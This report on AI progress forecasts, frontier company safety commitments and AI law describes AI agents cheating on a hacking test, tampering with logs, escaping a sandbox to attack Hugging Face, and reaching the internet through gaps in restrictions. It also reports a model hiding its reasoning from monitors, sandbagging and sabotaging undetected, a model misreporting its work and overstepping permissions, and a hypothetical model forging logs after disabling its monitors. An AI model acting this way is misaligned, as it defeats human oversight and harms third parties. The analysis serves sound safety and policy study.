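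Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers if METR is right. Progress depends on training compute and on how efficiently methods use it. In Anthropic's illustration, each triples in a normal year, for a 9-fold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold (81 / 3), which is three normal years of improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra estimates that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.

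Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute for experiments, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises the estimate to about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but such surveys are unreliable, so the match is weak support. The calculation does explain how a dramatic change in researchers' work could merely double the pace of progress.

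The loop accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 / 2), the third takes less than 7, and the times keep shrinking. If each needs twice as much work, every generation takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. The same degree of automation can therefore lead to an explosion or a slowdown, and nobody has measured the growth in work well enough to say which.

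In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings greatly strengthened his belief that better models supply much more research labour, and made him somewhat more confident that extra research leads to better models. He changed his mind least about the step of the loop between these, whether extra labour helps much when compute for experiments is scarce. A doubling of speed without extra compute does rule out the strongest version of the objection about compute, which he attributes to some economists. But compute could still become the limit later, and some methods may be discoverable only on larger training runs. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but regards an intelligence explosion after it as "far from inevitable".

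METR saw no bottleneck in compute, data or methods that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. IFP adds that gains in work a computer can check may not carry over to messier tasks. It also says full automation might do no more than continue the current trend, if each improvement takes much more work than the last.

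### The forecasts

Amodei's best-known forecast, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), concerns a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The new swarm would be about as badly misaligned, meaning that its aims would depart about as far from what its developers intended. Amodei worries that "in 6–12 months" such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote this in September, so the period runs from March to September 2027. The forecast assumes that progress keeps accelerating, and Amodei does not estimate how likely such a swarm is to appear.

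Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has warned of an AI takeover on two different timescales. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as quoted in Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* summarises a podcast in which Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, "with potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months", though this is Mowshowitz's wording and not a direct quotation. The two warnings are compatible, since a takeover that might happen within a year can also be a high risk over three.

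Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, said after METR's report that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Mowshowitz, who also takes the risks seriously, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He notes that small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates greatly change the forecast dates. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI says it aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

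Models built on earlier data give later dates. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, puts AGI between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier". It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which is a much broader achievement than automating AI research.

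The RAND Europe study also used a different method. It combined expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models to get an outside view, then assessed whether shortages of compute, data or better algorithms would make such dates implausible. The review covered about 300 documents and ended in November 2025, just after the start of the acceleration that METR later found. A similar review today would probably give earlier dates, but how much earlier would depend on whether the reviewers expected a speed-up on well-specified tasks to extend to most cognitive work.

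Both camps have made forecasting errors, so past errors do not settle which to believe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year", but in late 2026 models still could not meet a small research group's standard for its staff. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate its progress in ordinary work. Government plans need to allow for both errors. Mowshowitz makes the same point about 2027, arguing that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

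### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine the pace of AI's effects. They dispute the assumption that society will change about as fast as the models do. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they do not assume this will lead to superintelligence.

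Much of the evidence on real work fits this view. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and Epoch's and METR's tests both found a large gap. Kapoor, who welcomed METR's more open-ended tests, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's result also suggests how a huge gain in one step of a process can shrink before it reaches customers. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to fit it into its records system, train its staff and decide who answers for a mistake, and a higher test score doesn't speed up any of these steps.

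If effects depend mostly on institutions, as the three researchers argue, governments have more time than the capability charts suggest, and they can use it to reform those institutions. The researchers consider societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Stronger computer security and better preparation for epidemics would limit the damage from an attack, whoever was behind it and whenever it came, even if a company had set its thresholds in the wrong place.

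One reply is that some harms do not depend on organisations adapting. An attacker who gets hold of a capable model does not need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, and Amodei's swarm would not need a human user. Slow adoption could even increase the danger if defenders take years to install protections that attackers can get past in weeks. This reply seems right about cyberattacks but less so about biological weapons, where an attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. It also supports the case for the resilience that Kapoor and his co-authors recommend.

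Another reply is that AI laboratories are the organisations AI is most likely to change quickly, because they adopt new models at once, employ people who know how to use them and need nobody's permission to reorganise their work. METR's findings suggest that this change has already happened. The laboratories' progress then reaches everyone else as better products or new dangers. But OpenAI's figures show that even there agents do some jobs well and others badly, and that the process still depends on people. TasteVal is evidence that the gap in judgement is closing, at least for experiments with measurable results, so the disagreement is partly about whether the same will happen for open-ended work a year or two later.

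The argument matters less for the thresholds, because a model can reach the ability a threshold names long before ordinary businesses have changed. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, a country may have years between the arrival of a capability and most of its economic effects, but it may not have years before a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

### What an 18-month delay means

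The consequences for legislation are easy to calculate. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every d months, then over a delay of m months it grows by a factor of

2^(m / d)

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take effect 18 months after it passes, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, models would by then handle tasks about 6 times as long as when the bill passed. At the more recent doubling time of four months, the tasks would be about 23 times as long.

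| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 22.6 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

The last row covers about as long as the European Union took to get from a proposed AI Act to an adopted one. The figure of 512 should not be taken literally, because few trends that fast continue for three years and METR already struggles to measure the longest tasks. Fithian's work on the uneven scale also shows that a model that handles tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as capable or as dangerous.

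The doubling time matters most when a law has to be in force before a particular capability arrives. Suppose a model can now complete ten-hour tasks, and the danger begins at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching that level takes four doublings. Suppose also that a law passed today takes effect in 18 months. If each doubling takes seven months, models will reach the dangerous level in 28 months, ten months after the law takes effect. If each takes four months, they will reach it in 16 months, two months before the law takes effect.

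## What companies did as thresholds came near

Until a law takes effect, the main check on a frontier company is its own promises, which were easy to keep while models were weak. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or computer security. A year later that was no longer true, and keeping the promises had started to take time and money.

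### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company said AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a closed group of partners and briefed officials in the United States and Britain. It also published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. In the card, Anthropic said it was withholding the model from the public because of its "large increase in capabilities" and that the partners would use it for defensive security work.

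Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no published promise required any of this. The company used its general discretion to hold a model back, presumably giving up a good deal of revenue. That counts against the view that frontier companies release whatever they can sell, although the announcement was also a striking advertisement for the model. But without a threshold, nobody outside the company could tell which test result led to the decision, or what would have to change before Anthropic released a similar model.

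Outsiders could easily confirm that the model was not on sale, and the partners could see for themselves what it could do, but both groups knew much less about its use inside Anthropic. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. So a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release had already been in use inside the company for six weeks. Restricting the release protects against misuse by customers, but it doesn't limit what the model itself might do on the company's own computers.

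### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's framework did cover that danger. A model rated High for cyberattacks needs strong security during development, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI explained in 2025 that these measures were needed because a model able to get round containment and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. It began treating its leading models as High in February 2026, and in July some of its agents escaped from a test.

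The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI ran the models without their usual safeguards because it expected a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to contain them. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

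About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents did so. The agents did not appear to be trying to harm the company. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as part of the agents' effort to solve the test.

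According to the same report, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, told the company and began containing the problem. It informed the public on 21 July. OpenAI was quick to disclose what it knew, but it did not notice anything until six days after the break-in ended. One reason for the delay is that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools.

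It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke a promise. The requirement for misalignment safeguards applies to large-scale internal deployment, and a test is arguably not deployment. The framework is also meant for "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the attack did far less damage than that. The security requirement is the most likely breach, since the sandbox failed, but OpenAI itself judges whether its security meets the High standard.

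Outsiders learned far more about this incident than they usually do. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR (2026) stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in late July that the security firm CrowdStrike had also checked what the models did on the two companies' networks.

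OpenAI chose the week in scope, and the investigators concentrated on it, although OpenAI's report also described earlier incidents during training. Forlini (2026) noted in Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything. The Decoder reported that METR afterwards said investigators looking into the causes would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators can establish what the agents did from six days of July logs, but they need that further access to find out why the agents were disposed to do it.

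### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's plainest promise was that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

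Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold.

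The dates suggest that the threshold was not the reason OpenAI paused training. In September OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The Associated Press's Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places it in July, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, though the incident had made them more urgent.

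OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model publicly as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the word "specified". A halt that lasts until the company has specified its safeguards can end as soon as someone writes them down. OpenAI wrote new rules in August and allowed only work that met them to continue, so it can reasonably say that the standard existed before it declared the model Critical. Anyone who took "halt further development" to mean that training would stop will find this less convincing, because some training of Astra continued throughout August. The underlying problem is that OpenAI had set no Critical standard in advance, so it wrote one while it had a finished model waiting to go on sale, which is the situation that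 if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

The new safeguards were still substantial. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computation needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. In tests where people tried to trick the model into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident, which gave models tempting chances to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked in 56% of trials, and Astra in none.

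OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The test conditions were artificial, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. But these findings somewhat weaken the good results, because a model that is better at keeping its reasoning out of its chain of thought is also harder to catch behaving well only for the test.

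OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's abilities. The company itself judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

During the same weeks, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's denial. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said the research leaders for each subject report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

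The two sides agree about who now does the work but disagree about whether those people are still a team. The reorganisation broke no obvious promise, since the framework gives the important decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and a committee of the board. Constantin worried that no single team would see the whole picture any longer. Jain might see it, but outsiders cannot judge how well one executive can replace a dedicated group. The reorganisation also invited suspicion because it came weeks after the Hugging Face attack and just before the Astra results.

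### The September pause

By September OpenAI was using safety cases for its training runs, and one of them soon failed. On 20 September a model in training was supposed to search for obscure information offline. It found a gap in the network restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with the task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shut-off did not work and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

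OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the response was slow. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. If the September alert was top-priority, they were two hours late. Few other safety promises are precise enough for an outsider to make such a calculation.

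The failure also shows how a safety case can help a company diagnose and respond to problems. In July OpenAI had relied on a sandbox that did not hold, and it needed weeks to work out what had gone wrong. In September it had written down its assumptions, so it could quickly identify the false one and see which other runs shared it. It first stopped only the affected run, then about five days later paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

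Condon reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The company and the agencies said no confidential information had leaked. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, a rare case of outsiders finding something the company had not told them. OpenAI has not confirmed the attempt.

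OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October without access to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It had set its own agents to attack the few services through which models in training could still reach the internet, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. Models now practise on a stored copy of web material. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be.

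Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after its predecessor went on sale. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the cancellation is only modest evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and sales conflicted.

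### Reviews before internal use

OpenAI turned these improvised measures into a general procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model now moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees start to use the model for real work, OpenAI has to loosen the isolation, and safety depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

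The review before internal use is the most important addition. OpenAI had already learned why it was necessary from a model trained for very long tasks, which it described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees who tried the model encountered kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored access for a limited group. Under a framework concerned mainly with release, the decisive check would have come only after all of this had happened.

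Much still depends on OpenAI's discretion. It says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which is weaker than a requirement.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) also describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November to enforce its safety cases in research. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each job receives an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. If a person or a monitoring system cancels the number, the job's output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access.

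The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring program has decided to stop the job. In September that decision took two and a half hours, and in July OpenAI took almost a week to notice a problem. Control Room would have saved little time in either case unless a monitor had given the order automatically. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and has not said how often it has stopped a job or how many alarms were false.

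### Doubts among the staff

Six days after OpenAI published its procedure, Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* recounts that some thought the problems could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning or offer explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some feared that executives would put profit first. In some tests, the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at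 Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

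The report does not establish how common these doubts are, because its two dozen anonymous sources, though many for a news story, are a small and self-selected part of two large workforces. Its technical claims are easier to believe because OpenAI had published milder versions of them. OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and it had cancelled Astra's successor partly because of deception. Neither company disputed the staff's account in its quoted reply. Anthropic also pointed out the difficulty with keeping dangerous models in-house, which is that the July attack came from models that nobody outside OpenAI was using.

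### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to grade the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, and converted the results to the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2. The companies could also answer a survey. The table gives the overall results from July 2026 and the results for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole.

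| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
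| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI, for example, lost its C+ because its score was 0.02 points below the 2.3 cutoff. The wide gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative, as is the fact that no company got above a D+ for existential safety.

The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so it is not a neutral party. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores combine technical work with governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A company could therefore raise its grade by publishing more documents. The index came out at the beginning of July, so it does not cover the Hugging Face attack, the pauses or the new reviews.

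In its full report, the Future of Life Institute judged that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The companies had defended such changes before the index appeared. Anthropic pointed to less careful rivals, while OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its revision reflected what it had learned from its own tests, outside experts and the wider field.

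### How many companies moved their thresholds

Some people also make a stronger claim, that nine of the twelve leading companies have moved their thresholds. No original study has surfaced, and the claim should not be relied on until one does. The twelve are probably the companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. METR's list of those companies includes Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, which few would call leaders, and omits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

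*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to find out what each company had committed to. It is the most obvious candidate for the source, but assessing commitments is different from counting how many companies had changed their thresholds.

Any such count would also have to separate changes that strengthen commitments from changes that weaken them, sometimes within one company. Anthropic largely kept its thresholds but dropped its promise to pause. Google DeepMind added a lower set of levels that bring in safeguards earlier, but the index's reviewers still counted it among the four companies that had weakened or dropped a commitment to pause. The finding about four companies is more modest and better supported than the claim about nine.

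### Commercial pressure or better knowledge

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commercial pressure explains such changes. The group, which tracks changes to company safety policies and breaches of them, finds that companies consistently fail to hold to commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The timing of some changes is consistent with this. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment in February 2026, the same month its staff began using an early Mythos Preview. OpenAI reorganised its catastrophic-risk work while preparing to sell shares, and wrote its Critical standard when a Critical model was almost ready for release. None of this proves a motive, since a company is also most likely to rethink a threshold when a model is about to reach it.

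The opposing view, that companies revise their promises because they know more, also has good examples. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold safety buffer because it could not measure one, and keeping the number would have made the policy look more rigorous than it was. After July, OpenAI learned that tests were more dangerous than it had assumed and extended its monitoring to them at considerable expense, a change that anyone opposed to all framework revisions would also have to reject.

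The companies' stated reasons help to sort the cases. When OpenAI cut off internet access in training, it cited new evidence about what its models could do. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it argued mainly from what rivals would do and said little about the danger of the models. Similar reasoning supports a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. By the companies' own account, these are responses to competitive pressure. Someone who cared only about safety might also conclude that a lone pause achieves nothing, so the motive need not be greed. But a promise to stop gives the public little protection in a race if it lapses when competitors continue.

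The two pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether a company would wait six months for a safeguard while a rival took its customers. One lasted two weeks and the other about six days, and OpenAI still had a model level with the best in the world in November.

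## Duties the law already imposes

Since 1 January 2026, a frontier company that ignores its own safety framework may be breaking the law in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company can still weaken a commitment in its framework, as Anthropic did in February, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

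California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act were the main laws binding Western frontier companies in early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws rely almost entirely on disclosure, while the European law also lets an authority restrict a model.

### What each law requires

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

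The European Union sets a lower threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act states the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a more detailed way to meet them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
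|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | Published "in detail", reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly, with a yearly outside audit | Code: sent to the AI Office |
| Model report | Public, no later than release | As California | As California | Code: sent to the AI Office by release |
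| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | As New York | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No provision | As California | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
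| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, and the state emergency management agency | European Commission's AI Office |

The state laws require a framework to describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its protection against theft of the model and the risks of using models internally. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,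 or evading control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a far higher threshold, so a framework built around it could leave out disasters that the laws cover.

The public report on a new model can be short. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report is due only when the company makes the model available to others. For models used internally, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. Anthropic's staff could therefore use Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement without the company having to publish a report.

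New York's law changed a good deal after the legislature first passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act dropped whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside audits. But the text published by the New York State Senate goes beyond California's law in one respect, by creating a developer-funded office that can require further reports by regulation.

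Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legal summaries disagree about when some of its duties begin. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start date for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies that date only to the framework and the audit, so the other duties begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wilson Sonsini reads it the same way.

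The European law differs most in substance, because it requires a company to assess and reduce its models' systemic risks, whereas the state laws require it to describe how it does so. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice. X, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

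South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to assess and reduce risks and to have a system for responding to incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. China has no equivalent compute threshold, but it requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This gives Chinese officials more control over a release than any American state has, though the system is mainly for policing content.

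### How many companies and models the threshold covers

Published accounts of the 10^26 threshold seem to conflict. According to National Law Review, it probably covers only a handful of developers. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*, written in October 2025, cites a projection of around 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

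The two figures are compatible because one is a count of companies and the other is a count of models. A company that trains several large models a year soon has many above the compute threshold. The best estimate is that about five companies will meet both the compute and revenue tests in December 2026, probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with at most a few dozen models between them. The estimate cannot be much more precise because companies rarely publish their training compute. A large Chinese developer such as Alibaba could also qualify if its training runs are big enough.

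An official count of large frontier developers should appear in 2027. From January of that year, New York and Illinois require these companies to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and both states must publish a list of those that have filed. California's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. There is good reason to change them, because cheaper computing will bring more companies above a threshold fixed in FLOP.

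### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earned $900 million in revenue last year. The model's training compute is twice the American threshold and 20 times the European one, and the company's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Its staff in California, New York and Illinois use the model to write software, but Larkfield has not released it. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers find that the model has switched off the programs monitoring it, forged logs to hide this, and broken into the control system of an electricity company. The power stays on and nobody is hurt.

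Larkfield must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The state laws list four kinds, and most of them require that something terrible has already happened:

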